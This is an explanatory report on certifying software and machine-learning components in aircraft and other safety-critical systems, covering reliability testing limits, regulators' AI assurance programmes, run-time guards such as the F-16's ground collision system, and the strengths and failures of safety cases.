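Anyone on a flight with the hidden fault has a risk of one in 1,000 per hour, even though the average looks acceptable. Under the new rule, if the fault could stay hidden for more than one flight, the maker must show that adding another safeguard is impractical. The chance that the hidden fault is present must be at most 1 in 1,000, and the second failure must occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. The overall limit of one in a billion still applies.

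This protects passengers from a weakness in the old calculations, but it would not necessarily have caught the flaw in MCAS. The limits on hidden faults apply to conditions that the manufacturer has classified as catastrophic, and Boeing had not classified an MCAS failure that way. The law's requirement for realistic pilot response times more directly addresses Boeing's mistake.

### What testing can show

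Suppose that a regulator ignored the development process and simply tested the finished software. If the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, the tester needs a run so long that software failing at that rate would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

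Tan gives the same rule for separate trials, where *n* trials without a failure support a bound of roughly 3/*n*. Applied to aviation's grades, it gives:

| Grade | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one test unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
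| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A thousand units running day and night would still need 342 years to complete the test in the last row. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and fixing the fault would create a new program that the earlier test hours do not fully cover.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also considered running several separately written versions of a program and comparing their answers. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and demonstrating that independence would take as much testing as before. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that other evidence,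 such as a record of faults found and fixed or experience with similar products, could not support figures anywhere near one in a billion either. DO-178C accordingly sets no failure rate for software and relies on evidence about how people developed and checked it.

Even a feasible test needs a correct way to decide what counts as a failure. If testers had judged MCAS by its written specification, it could have run for three billion hours, pushing the nose down after every false sensor reading, without a recorded failure. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must choose cases at random from those the system will meet in real use, and reproduce its real operating environment.

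### Evidence for a trained component

Under DO-178C, engineers break requirements into smaller ones until they can trace each piece of code to a requirement. This does not suit a trained network, whose behaviour depends on its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged the difficulty in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

EASA's learning assurance replaces much of the tracing with evidence about the data and the training. Developers define the operating conditions and the data needed to cover them, then show that the data are accurate and representative. They train the model, verify it on separate data, and verify it again after converting it into the form that runs on the aircraft. They must also show that it handles new inputs and small disturbances.

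*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), by Asaadi, Denney and Pai, describes a network that helps an unmanned aircraft taxi. The network has more than two million adjustable parameters. It uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and conventional software steers the aircraft. The aircraft's safety goal is to stay on the runway, which the researchers translate into a limit on the distance from the centreline. They relate that limit to the network's accuracy, then estimate the network's errors and the uncertainty of that estimate. Without the limit for the aircraft, it would be impossible to judge from an accuracy figure whether the network is good enough.

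EASA wants a clear link between the evidence for the model and the safety assessment of the aircraft. It suggests that authorities ask what the system must not be used for, whether the role expected of people is realistic in abnormal conditions, and how operators will notice when performance is getting worse. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### The regulators' programmes in late 2026

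No European material on learned components is binding yet. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, its main technical guidance, in March 2024. The second issue covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may not be present.

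The formal rulemaking is less advanced than the guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet responded to them (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A further proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. The EU's AI Act leaves civil aviation largely to such sector rules (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

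The FAA has a plan but no equivalent requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, keeps the existing rules for aircraft and looks to industry standards for methods that suit learned components. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile. Evidence gathered before approval applies to a fixed model but may no longer apply to one that has changed.

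The agency also planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and said it would be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel, Unmanned Airspace reported. That would avoid one weakness in the oversight of MCAS, where the FAA was not directly involved with the software because its hazard rating was modest. It is still uncertain how to certify AI systems with confidence, according to *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository on research from 2021 to 2024.

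Industry is writing the missing standard through SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, sets out a development process for machine-learning parts of aircraft equipment. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. Tan still described it as a draft in an October paper. EUROCAE plans a companion report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027, so the standard may appear before the two bodies have settled how it applies to controllers trained by trial and error.

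Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 for developers in any industry. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers collect evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that the component is safe enough for its use. AMLAS starts from safety requirements that somebody else has set for the system, so a mistake in those requirements can pass into the component's safety case just as it passes through DO-178C.

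| Programme | Status in October 2026 | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Guidance in use since 2024, with a wider draft under revision | The component, linked to the safety assessment of the aircraft |
| EASA's general AI specifications | Proposed, with responses to comments pending | Both |
| The FAA's roadmap | A plan, not a requirement | Both, with existing rules for the aircraft and new methods to come for the component |
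| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Mainly the component |
| York's AMLAS | Published and voluntary | The component, starting from the system's requirements |

### The case for assuring the component

Many disasters involve parts that worked, but a company still has reason to improve its network as well as the system around it. The best reason is that some tasks require a learned component. Conventional instruments can measure an aircraft's height and speed, and simple software can check them against limits, but no hand-written program can recognise the variety of people, animals and vehicles that a camera may see. Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer to trust AI as little as possible, agree that a simpler function guarding a self-driving car often needs AI to see the road.

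A weak component also leaves the other defences with an impossible task. Suppose that an aircraft may hit an obstacle on the runway at most once in a billion encounters. If the network misses 3 obstacles in 100, all the other defences together can let through only this share of its misses:

1/1,000,000,000 ÷ 3/100 ≈ 1 in 30 million

By the rule of 3/*n*, confirming a failure rate of one in 30 million would take about 90 million tests without a failure, which is infeasible. If the network misses only one obstacle in 100,000, the other defences may let through one in 10,000 of those it misses. Engineers could then confirm the network's rate with 300,000 failure-free tests and that of the other defences with 30,000, which is demanding but feasible.

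The calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, but a second network may not fail independently of the first. Tan cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were substantially correlated. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Camera networks may behave differently, but engineers cannot assume that two networks will miss different obstacles. Weak components also led Uber and Ford to restrict automatic braking, because frequent false alarms would have made the braking dangerous.

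The National Academies want components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions and to detect inputs beyond their competence, such as an X-ray of a disease that was not in the training data. They acknowledge that such detection depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful, and consider it currently infeasible to understand a neural network well enough to rule out faults.

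The disagreement is about how much credit engineers should give the network in the safety assessment. The arithmetic favours improving the network as far as the evidence allows, especially where it is the only source of visual information, but this does not make the network responsible for what the aircraft does with its output. A taxiing network could measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline to the nearest centimetre and still guide it along a taxiway that the airport has closed.

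## Run-time guards and safety cases

A neural network that guides aircraft along a taxiway may have no information that the airport has closed it. Engineers could train the network to recognise closed taxiways, which is an example of what researchers call "safe AI". They could also add a simpler device that checks the aircraft's position against a current map and brakes if necessary. This would be part of the "safe use of AI", in which engineers try to make safety depend as little as possible on the model.

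### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers are too quick to try to certify the model itself. Testing alone cannot show that a model is reliable enough for a critical function, so engineers also need to know how it works inside, which rules out many of the most capable models. They would rather leave safety to conventional equipment and use AI to improve performance. In their example, AI makes a car's cruise control smoother, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI behaves badly, the collision-avoidance function intervenes more often, which is a reliability problem but not a safety problem.

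In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that "aligning" opaque models is an intractable problem, and that engineers should treat such models as untrusted parts and check them from outside. They want regulators to look at the deployed system and to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms.

The main argument against relying on conventional equipment is that it often cannot do the job. Winther and Fredriksen's collision example is optimistic, because Ford did not expect its emergency braking to reliably identify a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Winther and Fredriksen also suggest that cars could keep to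 their lanes by following a cable in the road, but this would require installing the cable.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit and that engineers will usually combine them. The practical disagreement is about how much credit a safety assessment should give the model, which depends largely on whether engineers can build a guard that works without AI.

### How a run-time guard works

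A run-time guard is a simpler, separately assured function that watches a component and overrides it when a safety limit is near. The arrangement has an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, and a simple backup controller that engineers understand well. A monitor decides which of them has control, and it repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
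2. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts where the machine would be after one more cycle under that controller, and whether the backup could still bring it to safety from there.
4. If the backup could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.

Engineers can build the monitor to check either the AI's commands or the machine's state. A monitor that checks commands blocks everything its rules do not allow, including commands that are better than those the rules allow. Winther and Fredriksen observe that this limits how clever the AI can be. A monitor that checks the machine's state leaves the AI more freedom, but it works only if the machine changes slowly enough for the backup to recover.

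If a run-time guard is the system's only protection, engineers have to show that the monitor will detect the danger and switch in time, that the backup can avoid an unsafe state from wherever it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the backup from working. This is easier when the system already has an independent safety function, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The guard then only has to prevent needless shutdowns, and engineers have to show that it cannot disturb the safety function.

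The switch comes early enough if this condition holds:

margin at the switch ≥ margin lost before the backup takes effect + margin lost during the recovery

### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a run-time guard. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented. Hobbs and Li stress that the system contains no machine learning. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with partners, it relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, and entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and the F-35 in 2019.

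The system continually predicts the aircraft's path. When that path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground, according to the Air Force Reserve Command.

A rough calculation shows how little time there is. Suppose that the aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive over flat ground, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. Suppose also that it needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright and start pulling. Gravity cancels about 1 G of the pull, and the remaining 4 G bend the flight path into a curve with a radius of about 1,600 metres:

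Height lost before the pull: 125 × 1.5 ≈ 190 metres

Height lost in the curve: 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

The system has to act at about 400 metres, roughly 3.2 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. If it acted one second later, the aircraft would crash.

Acting much earlier would also interfere with fighter pilots, who fly close to the ground on purpose, so the designers ranked not interfering above preventing collisions. Air Combat Command describes the rule against interference as a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. Hobbs and Li mention a study in which a pilot said that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to switch it off, so needless interventions could result in deaths later.

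In December 2026 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, announced that it would fit the system to Israeli jets. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of the company's Israeli branch credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Hobbs and Li gave the same numbers in 2023, so the count may be out of date. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain, which make up 75 percent of all F-16 deaths. If these estimates from the system's developer are right, it could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths.

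The F-16's record is good evidence that a guard can work, but it is an unusually favourable case. The ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance, so the guard does not have to recognise anything. There is also a usable gap between when an alert pilot would pull up and the last moment when pulling up still works. A car in city traffic often passes within a second or two of other road users during normal driving, so a guard there has much less room to act in time without interfering.

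### How a guard can fail or do harm

A guard may need the same perception as the component it watches. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace with a self-driving car. A conventional navigation system can tell whether the drone is about to leave its airspace. A guard in the car can check each planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion, but only if it knows where the other road users are. If the guard takes that information from the car's own network and the network has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits her.

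A guard that shares equipment with the system it protects may also fail along with it. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared off the island's east coast. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force considered a computer failure a possible cause. Taiwan had not yet installed Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, on these jets, and some people suggested that it could have prevented such accidents. But a former F-16 instructor warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system takes data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not act if that computer had failed. This warning is not a finding of the investigation.

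Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that engineers naturally worry about a protective function that fails to act, but an emergency shutdown in the wrong situation can also be dangerous. MCAS was reliable, yet it contributed to disaster by pushing the nose down to counter a danger that did not exist, and a reliable guard can contribute in the same way.

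Whether a guard makes a system safer depends on how good the controller already is. Suppose that in a million hours the controller creates 10 situations that would end in an accident, and that the guard prevents 9 of them. Suppose that the guard also intervenes needlessly 100 times, and that one in 50 of these interventions causes an accident:

Accidents prevented: 10 × 0.9 = 9

Accidents caused: 100 ÷ 50 = 2

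Suppose a run-time guard prevents 9 accidents and causes 2, so it is worth having. If engineers then make the controller ten times more reliable and leave the guard unchanged, the guard prevents only 0.9 accidents and still causes 2. Engineers therefore need to reassess a guard whenever they improve the component it monitors.

### Diversity, narrow conditions and layers

Engineers can use diversity to address shared weaknesses, by giving the guard different sensors or a second network with a different design and training data. They can also give the guard a simpler task. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, but the guard could treat both as objects and keep a generous distance from them.

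Diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but engineers cannot assume that they fail independently. Suppose that each of two systems misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses were independent, both systems would miss only one obstacle in 100 million. But if one obstacle in 100,000 is so strange that neither system can recognise it, both will miss at least one in 100,000, a thousand times as many. The woman whom another car threw under the Cruise taxi may have been such a case.

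Engineers can also narrow the operating conditions until a simple guard is good enough. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need AI to detect other traffic. For ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a highway guard could use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car down. The system then has to recognise which conditions the car is in. If it chooses the wrong guard, that guard may meet its specification and still fail to prevent an accident.

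Nuclear plants use layers of defence. An operating system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if both fail. Engineers base the safety claim on the shutdown system, but the limitation system is valuable because it makes expensive emergency shutdowns rare. A car could have similar layers. Suppose its main system correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A crude emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. A middle layer that also uses AI could change lanes earlier, so the emergency brake would not trigger.

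Layers can conflict, which is why Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking. The main system may also have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brake. Engineers therefore have to design the layers together. Methods such as STPA can help because they treat each guard as another controller that may give an unsafe command.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case combines this reasoning and the evidence for it in one argument. Engineers start with a top claim and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. Some engineers use the broader term "assurance case", which can also cover properties such as security.

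The argument in a safety case includes the context in which the system is used. Adler and Klaes describe a sensor that uses an infrared camera to detect workers near a machine. It works only if the camera can see their body heat, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what the workers wear.

For the taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be "the aircraft does not leave the open, paved surface more than once in 10 million taxi runs". The context could be daylight taxiing at two named airports, at no more than 20 knots. The table shows how engineers might support the claim.

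| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The network's estimate of the distance to the centreline is rarely more than a metre off | Tests on separate pictures from both airports | All the pictures date from before one airport repainted its lines |
| Interaction | The guard stops the aircraft before a wheel reaches the edge, whatever the network does | Braking trials at the highest speed on the wettest permitted surface | The network and the guard depend on the same satellite receiver |
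| Human role | The pilot does not have to notice a fault to keep the aircraft on the surface | Simulator trials with unannounced faults | Pilots override the guard after too many needless stops |
| Operation | Staff update the guard's map before a closure takes effect | An audit of past closures | Nobody is responsible when the airport closes a taxiway at short notice |

The layout makes gaps easier to find. If engineers had left out the last row, the other three claims could all be true while the aircraft followed the centreline of a closed taxiway into a construction site, so they would not establish the top claim.

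### Guidance from York and Assurance 2.0

In 2022, the York group behind AMLAS, the guidance for learned components, published a companion for whole systems called Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). Its eight stages cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, the safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. Unlike those using AMLAS, developers following SACE are expected to justify the system's safety requirements, so they should have a reason to consider closed taxiways before training the network.

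In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York combine SACE and AMLAS with an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They also add a part for general-purpose models, which may have dangerous abilities that their developers did not plan. The resulting safety case is broader, but reviewers have more to read and must make more judgements that no test can settle.

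*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) focuses on the quality of the reasoning in safety cases. It recommends that each step be deductive where possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. For example, engineers who divide a claim by hazard also need evidence that their list of hazards is complete. If they cannot provide it, they have to record the gap openly.

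They also ask how well the evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe compares the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

(*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)) ÷ (*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*))

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for weak evidence. Suppose the claim is that the aircraft leaves the taxiway once in 100,000 runs, and the alternative is once in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 runs without an incident has a probability of 99 percent under the claim and 90 percent under the alternative, so the measure is only about 0.05. After 50,000 runs without an incident, the probabilities are 61 percent and 0.7 percent, and the measure rises to 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating these numbers, but they think engineers should make the comparison at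 least roughly.

A "defeater" is a doubt that would undermine the safety case. Engineers should search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and either answer each one or change the system. One way to find defeaters is to write a countercase, which argues that the system is not safe. Some doubts will remain, but engineers should know about them and consciously accept them.

### Do safety cases catch errors?

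A well-known safety case failure involved a British military aircraft with conventional equipment, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a danger present in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before the fire.

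Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. He thought the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. In his view, a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

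Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier for the people who operate the aircraft to understand. He believed a better safety case would have worked, which is plausible, but he reached that view after investigators had identified the likely source of the fire. He also examined only one safety case, which had failed, so his findings cannot show how often safety cases succeed.

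In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, Leveson raised the more general objection that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She prefers hazard analysis because its purpose is to find out how a system could be unsafe. She also found little careful evaluation of whether safety cases work. By 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues had found enough faulty reasoning in real safety arguments to compile a taxonomy of common fallacies.

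Assurance 2.0 partly answers this objection by requiring engineers to write a countercase, so they cannot look only for support. But a team that wants approval can write a weak countercase, so independent reviewers still matter. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) expect some uncertainty to remain whatever method engineers use, because autonomous systems and their surroundings are so complex. They recommend revising the case repeatedly and being open about how strong its claims are.

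Researchers could test safety cases more directly by planting known flaws in the designs of several systems. Some review teams would receive a full safety case and others only the test results and hazard analyses behind it. If the teams with the safety case did not find more of the flaws, companies would do better to put the effort of writing safety cases into the analyses.
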